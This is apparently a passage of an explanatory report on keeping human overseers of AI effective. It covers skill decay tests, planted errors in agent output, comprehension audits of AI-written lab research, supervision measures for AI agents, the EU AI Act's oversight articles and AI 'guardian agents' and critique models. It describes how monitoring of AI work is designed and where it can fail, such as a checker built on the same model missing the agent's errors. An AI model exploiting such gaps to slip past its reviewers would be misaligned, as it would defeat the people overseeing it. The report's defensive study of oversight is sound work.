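Managers can measure how fast skill fades by repeatedly testing people without the machine. If a team's skill on Gan and Gan's scale falls from 4.00 to 2.89 over two quarters without practice, the team has kept about 72% of its skill, or about 85% per quarter, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. Managers can use that rate to calculate how large a reserve of skill they need. Small tests give only a rough estimate, but adding sound cases makes it more precise. In a test with 100 planted errors, increasing the number of sound cases from 100 to 400 would cut the standard error of d' from about 0.25 to 0.16,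 because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors in an AI agent's output during ordinary work. A reviewer who misses one may be tired or deferring to the agent, and the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. The main drawbacks are the time people spend on false problems and the risk that a planted error gets into real use. Staff may also object to constant testing, especially if managers use the scores to judge their performance. The scores measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

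### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One way to reduce deference is to have people record their own judgement before the machine shows its answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a case when they might otherwise accept a suggestion. A milder version lets people choose whether and when to see the answer. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 2021 study of such designs by Buçinca and others, and note early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

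Deciding first also gives people practice, so it might slow skill loss, though showing that would take a study lasting months or years. It takes longer, because the person has to do the whole task. Suppose a case takes 10 minutes to review with the machine's answer on the screen and 30 minutes without it. Requiring an unaided judgement on every case would triple the time, but requiring it on one case in ten would raise the average only from 10 minutes to 12. The other nine cases would have no protection against deference, and one unaided case in ten may be too little practice to preserve the skill. In Park and colleagues' model, even doing 20% of tasks without AI left people with less than a third of full competence.

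Accountability is a less demanding remedy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Warnings alone are less reliable, since training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in earlier studies.

Teaching people to distrust a machine can also backfire. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe the destroyer USS John McCain, whose captain had learned not to trust its faulty new navigation system and often used a backup manual mode. That mode switched off built-in safeguards, which contributed to a collision in August 2017 that killed ten sailors. People need to know when a machine is likely to be wrong, and general suspicion doesn't give them that knowledge.

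### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for people who supervise AI agents. The table shows six of them, with their likely costs.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | How it would work | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may do alone | Overload | The agent asks only about actions that need human judgement | Somebody has to predict which actions are dangerous |
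| Batch review | Overload and lost situation awareness | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all the changes together | An early mistake can affect later steps before anyone sees it |
| Questions at risky moments | Deference | Before approving, the person says what evidence would change their mind | Approvals take longer, and the answers may become routine |
| Breaks and shared shifts | Overload and fatigue | Several people take turns supervising a long task | More staff, and each new person has to catch up |
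| Rotation | Lost skill and fatigue | People alternate between work with the agent and work without it | The unaided work is slower |
| Independent reviewers | Deference | Nobody approves work from which they stand to gain | The reviewer may know less about the project |

These ideas draw on decades of research into other kinds of automation, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who supervise agents. Some could also conflict. For example, batch review reduces interruptions, but a person who sees the work only at the end may not know how the agent produced it.

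Employers could monitor whether the measures work. One warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, though managers would need to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them to confirm the problem. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the metric. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers track review time can leave a page open for longer.

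### Comprehension audits

An AI laboratory may produce far more code than its staff can read. *Comprehension Audits* proposes checking whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-written research understand it. An independent auditor would choose and study a contribution, such as a change to how the laboratory trains a model, then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The team would have to explain the design, code and results for up to about ninety minutes. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

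At least one person must understand each important aspect of the work, but no single person has to understand all of it. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If the team can't show that it understands the work, the company has to pause every release that depends on that work until the team can. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything.

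If teams fail to understand 10% of contributions, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one such contribution. The paper estimates that 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for about three months. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours in total, or about 45 per audit, and staff would spend roughly 150 hours, or about 7 per audit. Training the auditors and giving them access would take additional time.

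The real cost to a laboratory could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out the hours researchers would have to spend studying their AI's work before approving it, in case they were audited. That preparation is the point of the audits, but it would slow research and give companies a reason to weaken the standard. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might also avoid failing its teams. The paper suggests using outside auditors the company doesn't choose and an independent board to hear appeals.

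Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading laboratory. The proposed trial would test whether auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings, and would impose no penalties. If the auditors found few gaps, the teams might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy, and the trial couldn't show which. A team could also describe a program's design accurately and still miss a planted error, so a laboratory would need to test both skills.

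### When adding a person is the wrong rule

Lawmakers often respond to a weakness in software by requiring a person to take part in each decision. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Putting people and software together can combine their weaknesses, even though people handle unusual cases better and software is faster and more consistent. The person may slow the software down without having enough time or information to correct it.

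At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators took actions that uncovered the reactor core, which then partly melted. But one instrument showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. Another person in the control room would have seen the same misleading display.

A person may also see the mistake and have good reason not to correct it. Crootof and colleagues describe software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Its maker insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution. The doctor needs legal protection for a reasonable override, since more training wouldn't remove the threat of prosecution.

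Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first decide what the person is there to do. Someone who corrects errors needs time and expertise, someone who explains a decision to the people it affects may need different skills, and some people are there mainly to take the blame. The rules should then cover the whole arrangement, including the software, the training and the employer. US railway rules come closer to this. They require designers of certain train-control systems to keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, to give adequate warning before the operator must act, and to explain what the automation is doing. These requirements address situation awareness directly, but such detailed rules are expensive to write and follow, and may not be worth it where errors do little harm.

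### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

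The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. Organisations using a system only had to follow its maker's instructions on oversight, and didn't have to train the overseer. Article 26 of the final law answers part of this objection. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. An experienced loan officer appointed to oversee a bank's lending software may be fully qualified on the first day and much less able to judge an application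 five years later, and the Act requires no regular retest that would reveal the decline.

The World Economic Forum article argues that the law should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, as well as structured practice without it. A regulator could borrow the annual test from the reactor rules. The bank would have to switch off the software's recommendations and give its loan officer a set of past applications, some with planted errors. This would take perhaps a day or two a year for each overseer, plus the work of preparing fresh cases. It would test the officer's skill, but the bank would need a second set, with the recommendations on, to test how readily the officer defers to the software.

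### Relying less on human skill

Some organisations can reduce the amount of human skill they need, for example by adding a second automated checker. If two checkers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If both rely on the same faulty document, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second adds nothing. Buying the checkers from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that their misses are unrelated, so a company has to test both on the same cases.

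Where stopping is safe, a machine can shut itself down instead of handing control to a person. Crootof and colleagues give "return home" and "stop movement" as examples of safe responses to failure, and note that an automatic response may be safer than a human one when time is very short. A painkiller pump that stops when its sensor readings conflict may leave a patient in pain, but it prevents an overdose without anyone having to work out what went wrong. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its pilots still need to be able to fly it.

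When a checker fails, decisions that can wait can be delayed. A software company could hold back all changes until the checker is working again, though its backlog would grow. It could also hold back only the doubtful changes by accepting more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors caught by the organisation with the strongest checker from 21.5% to 50.6% when that checker first fails, with no extra skill. At the higher rate, one sound change in five has to wait for a second look.

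People can also oversee a system's overall results without reviewing individual decisions, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. For example, a hospital might compare its software's diagnoses with later test results and have the software retrained if it starts to miss more cases. This takes far fewer people and reduces overload, but it can't help the patients whose missed diagnoses revealed the problem.

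AI can also help the overseers. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents", which would monitor how a person works with another agent and warn when the person seems to have stopped checking. Researchers have also trained models to write critiques of other models' work for human reviewers. This help could let people supervise much more work than they can read, but reviewers may come to depend on it, deferring to the critiques and losing practice at finding faults themselves. If the AI helping the reviewer is built on the same model as the agent under review, it may also miss the agent's mistakes.

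The rules for comprehension audits try to limit this dependence. Auditors may use AI to prepare and look things up, but they have to question the team and justify the grade from their own understanding. Other employers could measure the dependence by switching off the reviewers' AI helper and planting errors for them to find. If the reviewers miss too many, the employer can train them or plan to stop the work whenever the helper fails.
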